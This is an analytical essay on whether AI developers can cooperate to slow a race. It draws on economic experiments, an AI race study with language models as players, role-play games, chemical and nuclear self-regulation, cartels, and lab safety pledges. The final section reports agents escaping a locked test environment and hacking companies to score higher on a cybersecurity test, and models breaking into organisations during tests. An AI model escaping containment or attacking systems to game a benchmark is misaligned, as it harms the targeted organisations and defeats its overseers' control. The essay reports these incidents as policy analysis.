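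These thresholds predict behaviour imperfectly, but better than whether a cooperative equilibrium exists. By their seventh game, 56 per cent of players cooperated in the opening round when the threshold was at most one half, compared with 16 per cent in the other games. The trait that matters may be how people cope with not knowing what the other player will do. A person's very first choice in these experiments predicts their later ones, but Dal Bó and Fréchette describe an experiment in which this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether players had talked and agreed to cooperate.

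Among AI developers, character should therefore matter least while they expect to compete for many years and can see when another breaks an agreement. If one developer gets close to a decisive lead, its rivals will depend much more on the character of the people who run it.

### The same rule in sixteen places

The strongest evidence against a purely institutional explanation comes from Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*. They ran the public goods game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 participant pools, in cities including Boston, Chengdu, Athens and Muscat. The students were similar in age and came from middle-class or upper-middle-class families. They stayed in the same groups of four for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Each punishment point cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3.

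Without punishment, average contributions ranged from 4.9 to 11.5 tokens across the pools. With punishment, they ranged from about 6 of the 20 tokens (29 per cent) in the least cooperative pool to about 18 (90 per cent) in the most cooperative. This gap of about 12 tokens under identical rules is larger than the 9.5-token increase from adding punishment in Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups. It compares the two extremes of 16 pools, so it exaggerates the typical difference, but it is still large.

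The pools differed only slightly in how heavily they punished free riders, but far more in antisocial punishment, which means punishing people who gave at least as much as the punisher. Antisocial punishment was rare in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham and most common in Muscat and Athens. In some pools, students punished generous players as harshly as free riders.

Punishing contributors ruins the rule because it can make free riding more profitable than contributing. Five punishment points cut a lone free rider's earnings to 29 tokens, which is less than the 32 from contributing. But if contributors can expect two points of punishment themselves, they end with 26, less than the free rider. For contributing to earn more here, the punishment for giving nothing must exceed the punishment for giving everything by more than four points.

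The results fit this explanation. The more antisocial punishment a pool had, the less its low contributors raised their contributions after being punished (rank correlation −0.87). In some pools, punishment did not increase cooperation at all. Revenge explains some of the antisocial punishment. Across the pools as a whole, students who received more punishment in one round did more antisocial punishing in the next. They couldn't see who had punished them, but a free rider could guess it was a contributor.

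Herrmann and colleagues found more antisocial punishment in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. The result is therefore weaker evidence for the importance of character than it first appears. Students who grow up with unreliable courts may learn to treat any punishment as an attack, in which case institutions outside the laboratory affected how they behaved in it. Whether or not this explains the result, the written rule did not determine the outcome.

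The ranking doesn't divide neatly between democracies and dictatorships either. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* describes a commentary by Herbert Gintis that linked low antisocial punishment to democracy, but notes that China is an exception. Chengdu ranked between Zurich and St. Gallen. The Chengdu students' behavior doesn't support the idea that Chinese participants would punish people who keep a shared rule, though it can't show how the Chinese government would treat an AI agreement.

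For AI developers, the main danger is letting rivals punish each other. An outside body that penalises only proven breaches would give them less opportunity for spite and revenge, provided they accepted its judgement.

### Who pays for the rule?

Somebody has to pay for inspectors and sanctions, and a sanctioning system is itself a public good. Everyone benefits if it works, so each party would rather the others paid.

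Distrustful people have more reason to want a rule that makes everyone contribute. Suppose such a rule makes all four players give their full 20 tokens, so that each earns 32, before subtracting the 4 tokens each must pay to set it up. A trusting player, who thinks everyone would give 15 without the rule, expects to earn 29. The rule would gain her only 3 tokens, less than it costs, so she won't pay. A distrustful player, who thinks everyone would give only 5, expects to earn 23 without the rule. She would gain 9 and should be glad to pay.

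The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi tested a theory along these lines in Japan and then repeated the experiment with 48 groups of four Americans. The Americans trusted others more than the Japanese had, and they cooperated more when there was no sanctioning system. The theory also predicted that the two nationalities would pay different amounts towards a sanctioning system, but no difference appeared, so in this comparison greater distrust did not lead people to spend more on enforcement.

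One possible reason is that distrust also makes people doubt that others will pay their share. If the rule needs all four payments and nobody gets a refund, the distrustful player risks 4 tokens to gain 9. She should pay only if she thinks there is more than a 44 per cent chance that the other three will all pay, which means being about 76 per cent sure of each of them. So she may want the rule more than the trusting player does and still not help to set it up.

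A refund solves this problem because she risks nothing by offering if nobody pays unless everybody does. For AI developers, the equivalent is an agreement that binds no one until all the major developers have joined. This requires much less trust than asking one company to slow down first and hope that others follow. Fining every racer requires even less trust once there is an outside authority to impose the fine, but somebody must still create that authority.

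The refund doesn't persuade the trusting player, who still thinks the rule isn't worth 4 tokens. Whether it persuades a free rider depends on how much he expects the others to give without a rule. If he expects 5 tokens each, he earns 26 by giving nothing, so even he would pay 4 to reach 32. If he expects 10 each, he already earns 32 and has no reason to join. Similarly, if careful AI developers hold back voluntarily, a careless rival may have less reason to accept a binding rule.

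## Experiments and simulation games about AI races

Some researchers have built experiments and role-playing games around a race, because AI developers are trying to get ahead of each other and a public goods game has no winner.

### A prize for whoever is ahead

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited volunteers online and paired them at random. Each player ran an imaginary company competing for "technological supremacy". Each round, the players simultaneously chose either a safe move, worth 1 step, or an unsafe move, worth 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's move, earnings, risk and position.

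Each round also paid a few points, at 50 points to the pound.

| Player's move | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

*Points to the player in each round.*

The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last, which makes nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players got 50 each. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who played unsafe in three rounds out of nine had a 20 per cent chance of losing everything. Tied players faced the same kind of risk, but a player who finished behind faced none.

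The maximum risk determines what kind of game this is, at least for players who make the same move in every round.

| What the two do throughout | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both play safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| First plays unsafe, second safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| First plays safe, second unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Both play unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

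*Expected points to the first player, calculated from the formulas of Fernández Domingos and Han.*

At 10 per cent there is no dilemma, because two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones. At 60 and 90 per cent the game is a stag hunt. At 60 per cent a player should stay safe only if they are at least 68 per cent sure that the rival will too, but at 90 per cent they need to be only 3 per cent sure.

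Players could also change their move from round to round, which made a small lead very tempting. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, a single unsafe move wins the whole prize. Even if the maximum risk of a setback is 90 per cent, one unsafe move carries only a 10 per cent risk, so the player can expect about 99 points instead of 59.

### The predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses before collecting data. They expected people to play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60. But from the second round on, people played unsafe 56.4 per cent of the time at the higher risk and 55.8 per cent at the lower, a difference that could easily be chance.

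The experiment also tested whether players' taste for risk predicted unsafe play. Before the race, each player chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70. The choice did not predict how they raced.

The first null result is less surprising than it looks in the table, because the reward for a single unsafe move against a safe rival hardly depends on the maximum risk. The move is worth about 103 points when the maximum risk is 60 per cent and 99 when it is 90 per cent. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because people played unsafe more than half the time, not just once.

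The researchers added the 10 per cent version after seeing these results. People played unsafe more often in it, 64 per cent of the time, with an effect size of about 0.3 compared with either of the other versions. However, the researchers recruited for the three versions at different times, and South Africans made up 69 per cent of players in the 10 per cent version, 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version and 43 per cent in the 90 per cent version. The difference in unsafe play was not statistically significant in regressions that adjusted for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk.

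### Following the rival's last move

After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 people. Such exploratory analysis is good for finding hypotheses but weaker for testing them, because a researcher who looks for enough patterns will find some by chance.

| What might predict an unsafe move | Coefficient | Odds of an unsafe move multiplied by | p-value |
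|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's last move was unsafe | 0.607 | 1.8 | 0.002 |
| Each step ahead of the rival | −0.296 | 0.74 | 0.048 |
| Player's own first move was unsafe | 0.217 | 1.2 | Between 0.05 and 0.1 |
| Player's own last move was unsafe | −0.193 | 0.82 | Above 0.1 |

*From the fullest regression of Fernández Domingos and Han. The figure for the rival's last move applies when the player's own last move was safe, the figure for position when both last moves were safe, and the figure for the player's own last move when the rival's was safe.*

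The rival's last move was the factor most clearly associated with whether a player played unsafe. A player who would otherwise play unsafe half the time would do so about 65 per cent of the time after the rival played unsafe. Even this result is less certain in a second regression, which lets each pair have its own general level of unsafe play and reduces the coefficient to 0.282 (p = 0.057). This regression may understate how much players influenced each other, because it treats a habit that a pair developed early in the race as part of that pair's general level.

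The experiment provides only thin evidence for the claim in the paper's title that falling behind drives unsafe development. Being behind is clearly associated with unsafe play only when both players have just played safe, and even that association stops being statistically significant if the regression leaves out the first move. When the player has just played unsafe and the rival safe, being ahead is instead associated with slightly more unsafe play. A real effect may still be hidden in the data, since players mostly got ahead by playing unsafe and may simply have continued. But the experiment only weakly supports the idea, from one of the one-shot models, that a laggard will race whatever the leader does.

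### What the experiment held constant

Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure and promote cooperation, rather than address only individual risk. This may be good advice, but it doesn't follow from the experiment. Every player competed with one rival for the same 100 points. Nobody raced alone or for a shared prize, made a binding promise, or could punish a rival, so we can't tell whether less competition would have made people safer. Fehr and Gächter could draw conclusions about punishment because they ran their experiment both with and without it.

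The paper acknowledges that it held competition constant. It varied a private penalty, the nearest thing in the experiment to a fine. Raising the penalty's maximum from 60 to 90 per cent changed nothing, but it would also be a mistake to conclude that fines don't work, because the penalty fell only on winners and a player could win while running very little risk.

We can infer little about character from the null result on taste for risk, because people may be selfish or generous whether they avoid gambles or enjoy them. The researchers didn't measure generosity or trust, and generosity modestly predicts cooperation in other games.

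The first move may be evidence that character matters. Players made it knowing nothing about their rival, so the choice must have come from something they brought with them, such as a wish to win, a guess about what strangers do, or a misunderstanding of the rules. In a simpler regression that left out the last moves and the position, players who began with an unsafe move had about 34 per cent higher odds of playing unsafe later. The paper calls this "early behavioural momentum", but a lasting disposition would produce the same pattern. Assigning some players' first moves at random could separate the two explanations. If players assigned an unsafe first move kept playing unsafe, momentum would be the better explanation.

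The risk also differed from the one people fear from AI, because a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. A player could even do better by losing. Suppose that the maximum risk is 90 per cent and two players play unsafe for nine rounds, except that one of them opens with a safe move. That player finishes half a step behind and keeps 16.6 points, while the winner can expect only 11.8. In a real race, the developer that comes second would not be protected from a catastrophe caused by the winner's AI.

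### Language models as players

Testing shared prizes, inspectors and so on would take many more volunteers, so researchers might want to use language models instead. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, put seven models through the same race in August 2026. They first reran the original regression on the human data and got almost identical coefficients. This confirms the calculation but not the finding, because the data came from the same people.

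A model can produce a plausible series of moves without understanding the game. To check for this, the team asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, questions about the race.

| What the model had to do | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recall a rule | 97.4% |
| Work out the final score | 53.3% |
| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37.0% |
| Update the state after a move | 22.2% |
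| Calculate an expected payoff | 16.7% |

*Results of Pham and colleagues.*

So the model was accurate about the rules but often failed to track the race. Its choices also depended on irrelevant details. When the letters P and Q replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe", the story around the game affected the model's moves if P meant safe, but not if Q did.

Qwen wasn't one of the seven models the team compared with people. Larger models may well follow the game better, but without the same check on them, we don't know whether their moves reflect the incentives.

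In the first five rounds, the seven models' average rates of unsafe play ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. People averaged 56 per cent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 per cent, but players with similar averages can behave very differently. Pham and colleagues compared the races with 11 common patterns of play. People's races covered all 11, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fitted one of two. About half of GPT-5.4-nano's races fitted none.

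The models also responded to different things than people did. Claude Opus 5 almost always played unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, whereas people's play hardly changed between maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent. Describing a model's executive as risk-loving rather than very cautious raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own taste for risk made no difference to their play. The description works as an instruction on how to play, so it isn't a substitute for measuring someone's disposition.

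A simpler objection to using models as volunteers is that the team's 60 records of play from each model are more like one person playing 60 times than 60 different people. Models could still help researchers find confusing instructions before paying anyone to play, but a study of how much character matters needs players whose characters differ the way people's do.

The choice of model can also decide whether a simulation ends in an arms race or a treaty. *GT-HarmBench* tested 15 models on scenarios such as a defence minister deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their development. Across its prisoner's dilemmas, Grok 4.1 Fast chose the action that was best for both sides together 2 per cent of the time, while Claude 4.5 Opus did so 98 per cent of the time. Changing the rules of the games improved outcomes by up to 31 per cent, and mediation worked best.

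### Governments and companies around a table

The volunteers in the race experiment could only choose between two buttons. Role-playing exercises let people negotiate, bluff and threaten, which is closer to what governments and companies do but makes the results much harder to interpret.

The best-known exercise of this kind is *Intelligence Rising*, which Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University and other academics have been developing since the late 2010s. It began as free-form role-play, and the designers later added structure with cards and dice. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game typically has four teams, which play governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A full game takes four to five hours.

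The game's designers reported in a 2024 paper that "a race dynamic generally emerges between tech firms". Firms stressed safety when they talked to governments but often neglected it internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system.

The word "generally" is too vague to show how often teams cooperated, and even an exact figure would depend on the rules. The designers decide how much safety work slows a team down, what a team can find out about its rivals and what it takes to win. If speed wins the game and safety work uses up turns, teams will race for the same reason as in a payoff table. A game can't validate an assumption that its designers may have built into it, although Axios wrote that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition.

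The designers made the game partly to explore possible futures and partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. Gruetzemacher told Axios that he would like members of the Trump administration to play it so that they would realise that developing AI responsibly requires some coordination. This is a good use for a teaching game, but it means we shouldn't treat the results as independent evidence that coordination is necessary.

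The results also depend on who plays. In one session that Gruetzemacher ran himself, two people played the United States and one each played China, Tencent and Alphabet. The person playing China had played before and used large amounts of resources on secret moves early in the game. This may show what an experienced player thinks the game rewards, but it's hardly evidence of how the Chinese government would act.

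Role-play is more useful for finding moves a simpler model leaves out. A player who fell behind in the online race could catch up only by playing unsafe, but a government in that position in *Intelligence Rising* could attack. A company could also reassure a government about safety while skipping precautions, which suggests an agreement relying on companies' own reports would be easy to evade.

Gruetzemacher also says that race conditions are very sensitive to who holds power in the United States. If so, leaders matter as well as rules, but the effect of a change of president in a game depends partly on how the designers represent it and who plays the president. To separate the effects of leaders and rules, designers could have the same group play with and without inspectors, then have several different groups play under the same rules. They would need many sessions of four or five hours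 each, and players who hadn't learned how to win the second game by playing the first.

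## How other industries have regulated themselves or colluded

The designers of a role-playing game decide the consequences of cheating. Rivals in real industries have had to work these out themselves. Some have kept to shared limits for decades, while others have only promised to.

### A code without penalties

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so the whole industry's reputation suffered. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 to 14 per cent. The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code of conduct that all its members had to adopt.

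The code contained more than 100 management practices but no limit on pollution. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. It had to keep reducing waste, but in principle it could do so by using less office paper. The association could expel members who ignored the code, but in the first decade it expelled nobody. A board member called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Part of the reason was antitrust law, which often prevents trade associations from penalising their members and also limits what AI developers can agree among themselves.

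Supporters of the programme thought it could work anyway, because executives would be embarrassed to lag behind their peers, new values would spread through the industry, and companies would teach each other cheaper ways to cut pollution. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested this by comparing members with non-members, using the reports on toxic emissions that American plants must file with the government.

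They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and scored the plant by how far its emissions were above or below the prediction.

Members were dirtier than comparable non-members when the programme began, and they then improved more slowly, though this second finding is less certain. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox looked only at changes within each company, but few companies joined or left after 1990, so this test had little data to draw on. Members did not improve faster in either test.

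The chemical industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, but after 1990 the improvement sped up only among firms outside Responsible Care, while members continued at about their old pace. Without a comparison between the two groups, the programme would have looked like a success. An AI developer's report that its models are getting safer could mislead in the same way if every developer's models are getting safer.

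King and Lenox blame the lack of sanctions. Companies with poor records could join to look respectable, and once they had joined, nobody made them improve. But companies that expect trouble cutting pollution may be the most eager to join, in which case they would have improved slowly anyway.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this by relying on the fact that a company joins with all its plants. If Dow Chemical is under local pressure over a plant in New Jersey, it has more reason to join, and its plant in Louisiana then becomes a member for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. Since pollution was falling by about 4 per cent a year, this was equivalent to losing more than three years of progress.

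One weakness of the method is that a company under pressure in New Jersey might move its dirtiest production to Louisiana, which would look like an effect of membership. The size of the increase is also uncertain. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version with fewer plants, put the average effect on pollution per employee anywhere from a 2 per cent decrease to a 12 per cent increase. So membership may not have increased pollution, but there is no sign that it reduced it much.

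Self-regulation has worked better against accidents than against pollution. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership in a self-regulation programme prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent, although another method put the reduction at only 0.66 accidents. One likely reason is that an explosion injures a company's own workers and stops its own production, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. A company therefore has some reason to follow good advice about accidents even if nobody checks. Similarly, a voluntary code might lead AI developers to stop their models from deleting customers' files but do much less about dangers mainly to outsiders.

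### When outsiders began to check

Outsiders had trouble finding out whether members kept to the code. In 1992 a campaign group telephoned 192 member plants with nine questions about their policies, which the programme required them to make public (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*). Only 58 per cent responded, and only 17 per cent of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996, but when the group repeated its test two years later, only a quarter of the plants were able and willing to provide the information.

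When the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* reported the research in 2002, the industry could reply that it had replaced the old codes with a modernised management system. From 2005, members also had to obtain certification from independent auditors and renew it every three years.

This was the remedy King and Lenox had hoped for, but it doesn't seem to have made much difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents.

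| Study | Plants | Years | Outcome | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 | 1987–1996 | Emissions | Members improved no faster than non-members |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 | 1988–2001 | Emissions | Membership raised them by 15.9% |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 | 1988–2001 | Accidents | Membership cut them by 69%, or less by another method |
| Vidovic and colleagues | 821 | 1996–2010 | Emissions | Certification had no discernible effect |
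| Li and colleagues | 1,136 | 1996–2010 | Accidents | Certification had no significant effect |

*Studies of Responsible Care in the United States.*

These results don't rule out a small benefit, and certification may have come too late to show a large one. By 2002, government regulation had caught up with the programme's requirements. Li and colleagues found in their 2014 draft that after 1995, members no longer had reliably fewer accidents than non-members.

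Another likely reason is that the auditors certified management practices. They could confirm that a company had a procedure for reducing waste, but the company still decided how much waste to produce. Evaluators inside an AI company would have the same problem if they could check only whether it followed its own safety policy, and that policy set no limits on what it could do.

### Every plant a hostage

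The nuclear power industry also began to regulate itself after a disaster. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and shares in electrical utilities fell across the industry. Later that year the companies that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its founding chairman explained that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee" (quoted in Barnett and King, *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*).

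INPO inspects each plant with teams that include staff from other nuclear companies, then gives the plant a grade. The grade affects the company's insurance premiums as well as its pride. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can shut a reactor down, backs up INPO. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant by the time they wrote, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one case.

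The political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in the 1990s, judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer at American reactors in the decades after Three Mile Island. But the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, operators gained experience, and companies earn more when a reactor runs without interruption.

With Responsible Care, researchers could compare members with non-members. They couldn't do this for INPO, because every company that ran a reactor joined. We also can't work out the NRC's contribution by imagining INPO without it. Inspectors from rival companies may get more candid answers than a regulator would, but companies worry more about a bad report if a regulator might read it. If each depends on the other in this way, the credit can't be divided between them.

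Comparing INPO with Responsible Care doesn't isolate the effect of sanctions, because the two differ in other ways. INPO had fewer members, and they competed less because most utilities then had a local monopoly and regulated prices. A utility that taught another how to run a reactor safely didn't lose customers to it. AI developers are also few, but they compete much more fiercely, so a developer that shares safety techniques could lose customers if those techniques also improve a rival's product.

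### Restraint that pays

A price cartel is an agreement between rivals to charge more, which usually means selling less. Each member would earn more by secretly undercutting the others, so the members are in a prisoner's dilemma. Courts generally won't enforce the agreement, and in many countries it is illegal.

The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that the temptation to cheat would destroy most cartels. Members have a reason not to cheat if they deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose that *n* equal firms share the profit a monopolist would make, and that a firm that cheats can take all of it for one round, after which the cartel collapses and nobody makes a profit. Keeping to the agreement is then worthwhile if the discount factor is at least 1 − 1/*n*. That is 0.5 for two firms, 0.8 for five and 0.95 for twenty, so firms must value future profits more as their number grows.

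In practice, many cartels last for years. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed a wide range of studies and found that cartels last about five years on average. But their lifespans vary widely. Many collapse within a year, many others last five to ten years, and some last for decades.

Cheating ends some cartels, but less often than Stigler's argument suggests. More often, cartels end because high prices attract new competitors or because members can't agree on how to adjust when conditions change. Both problems would threaten a pacing agreement, since outsiders could catch up and a new training method could make a limit that once seemed fair favor one company.

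Members of successful cartels put a lot of work into watching each other. They report their sales to one another or to a third party, or sell through a joint agency, which makes it hard to offer secret discounts. Senior executives often agree on policy and leave routine checks and haggling to lower-level managers.

Good information also helps prevent mistaken retaliation. A firm whose sales fall may not know whether a rival has cheated or customers are buying less. It may then have to start a price war even when nobody has cheated, because otherwise rivals could cheat and blame weak demand.

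It's harder to show that monitoring makes cartels last. Zhou studied 135 cartels discovered by the European Commission. Some exchanged information and compensated members based on it, but these did not last significantly longer than the rest. When Zhou corrected for which cartels choose such arrangements, the results were consistent with the theory that the arrangements help cartels last.

*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011) found that cartels with a plan for compensating members when demand changes were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up, but the retaliation may not have been the cause, since cartels already in trouble have more reason to punish. In laboratory experiments, too, punishment worked best when players rarely had to use it.

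Levenstein and Suslow also found that cartels were more likely to break up when individual members were financially weak, while market interest rates had little effect. A firm that may not survive the year has little reason to protect next year's profits. An AI developer that is running out of money might therefore break a pacing agreement even if its leaders sincerely supported it when they signed.

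Cartels are good evidence that restraint doesn't require kind or public-spirited people. Their members hold back for profit, at their customers' expense, and some keep it up for decades. But a successful cartel earns its members more money while it lasts. Pacing would instead cost developers revenue in return for a lower risk of disaster, and they might never know whether a disaster would have happened. Cartel members can also repair most of the damage from cheating by cutting their own prices, whereas a developer might not recover from a rival's decisive lead.

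### Which conditions matter

Having few firms helps an industry collude, but it isn't essential. Levenstein and Suslow describe many successful cartels in industries with many firms, and almost all of these cartels relied on an industry association to organise them. Having few firms matters more where the law restricts what associations may do.

Making conduct visible is not enough either. The emissions of every large chemical plant were public throughout the period King and Lenox studied, yet members of Responsible Care did no better than non-members. The raw figures were hard to interpret without adjusting for toxicity, plant size and type of product, and the association did not penalize members based on them. Cartels watch something simpler, such as prices or sales, and their members can respond to what they see.

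A shared reputation gives rivals a reason to organise, but they may protect the reputation without fixing the problem. Barnett and King examined how share prices moved after 92 industrial accidents between 1980 and 2000. An accident at one chemical company lowered other companies' share prices more after Bhopal than before, but this effect shrank once the Responsible Care programme existed. The programme therefore seems to have protected the industry from its members' accidents even though it failed to reduce their pollution in the same years. A trade association can restore public confidence by advertising, which can't restore the fish in a shared fishery. AI developers who fear a catastrophe have a reason to prevent one, but those who mainly fear regulation may be content to look careful.

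Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, which draws on King's research, lists pressure from government or campaign groups among the features of effective programmes, along with impartial checks and a way to revise the rules. Cartels show that firms can restrain themselves without an outside threat when restraint is profitable. The case for such a threat is strongest when restraint costs each firm money and mostly benefits other people, as with pollution and probably with pacing AI development.

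### Founded after a disaster, or caught

These cases are not a fair sample of attempts to cooperate. We know about many of the cartels only because somebody caught them. Suppose investigators have a 10 per cent chance each year of discovering any existing cartel. They will find about 65 per cent of the cartels that would otherwise last ten years, but only 10 per cent of those that would last one. Short-lived cartels will then be underrepresented, which makes cartels look more durable than they are. The data can also be biased the other way, because discovery cuts some cartels short and the best-hidden ones may never be found. Levenstein and Suslow warn that we don't know how the cartels that escaped notice differ from the rest.

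The evidence on self-regulation also has a selection problem. Nash notes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe. We hear much less about industries whose companies discussed a code and gave up. Responsible Care and INPO both followed notorious accidents, which made rivals easier to persuade and also drew closer attention from regulators. AI developers may need to agree before a comparable disaster, when rivals are harder to persuade, and we can't tell from either case how often companies manage that.

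## What AI developers have done, 2023 to 2026

AI developers began with promises that nobody could enforce, as the chemical industry did. In 2026, several of them had accidents of their own and tried to slow down, first separately and then together.

### Promises with a way out

In July 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, and eight more companies signed that September. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), the companies promised to make sure their products were safe before release, to secure their systems and to earn the public's trust, until regulation covered the same issues. At first the commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so a company slightly behind the leaders could improve its models without the commitments applying to them. The September version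 instead applied to models more powerful than the company's own best one.

The researchers scored 16 companies (Apple had joined in 2024) on what they had publicly disclosed about each commitment. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who steals them run it. They averaged 17 per cent on this, and 11 scored zero. A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it would also score zero, so the figures may understate what companies do. But if outsiders can't tell whether a company keeps its commitments, its rivals probably can't either, and so have little reason to keep their own.

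At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Zhipu AI of China, went further than earlier promises. They agreed to set thresholds above which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. As written, the commitment applied even if rivals went ahead. But each company set its own thresholds and judged its own models, and nobody could penalise it for breaking its word.

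Some companies also wrote exceptions into their policies. Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's policy at the time contained a similar exception.

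Such a clause makes a developer a conditional cooperator. It might deter a rival from dropping its safeguards, if the rival fears that others would then drop theirs. But the developer itself decides whether the rival's safeguards are comparable, and it would gain from relaxing its own. If every developer has a clause like this, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its 2023 pledge to pause development if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace.

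Anthropic repeated the argument in *When AI builds itself*, its June essay on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes the essay's warning that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. He also quotes the statement that replaced the old pledge, in which Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

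Critics thought little of the promise remained. The newsletter Transformer headlined its article on the February change *The end of voluntary pauses*. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* calls the June version "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, doubted that it was a genuine call to slow down.

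Anthropic had also weakened a promise before. In May 2025, about a week before announcing stronger security, it narrowed the standard it was about to meet. The standard no longer required protection against theft by employees with access to the systems that handle model weights. Anthropic called this a minor change.

The new condition is hard to meet, as the critics say. By Amodei's account, American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a pledge that applies only to a developer with a significant lead will rarely apply. But the old pledge had a problem too, since a visible commitment to caution persuades a rival to be cautious in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic acted as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma when it dropped the pledge, though it described itself as a player in a stag hunt by offering to pause if the others did.

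### Pausing after an accident

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped from a locked testing environment. They had then hacked at least two companies, Modal Labs and the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test, Axios reported. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 agents escaped and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face.

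Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". OpenAI suspended work on its next model, Astra, and paused reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the training pause lasted two weeks and that the company restarted its largest planned run on 28 August. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September.

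Anthropic had accidents too, when its models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests. The company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

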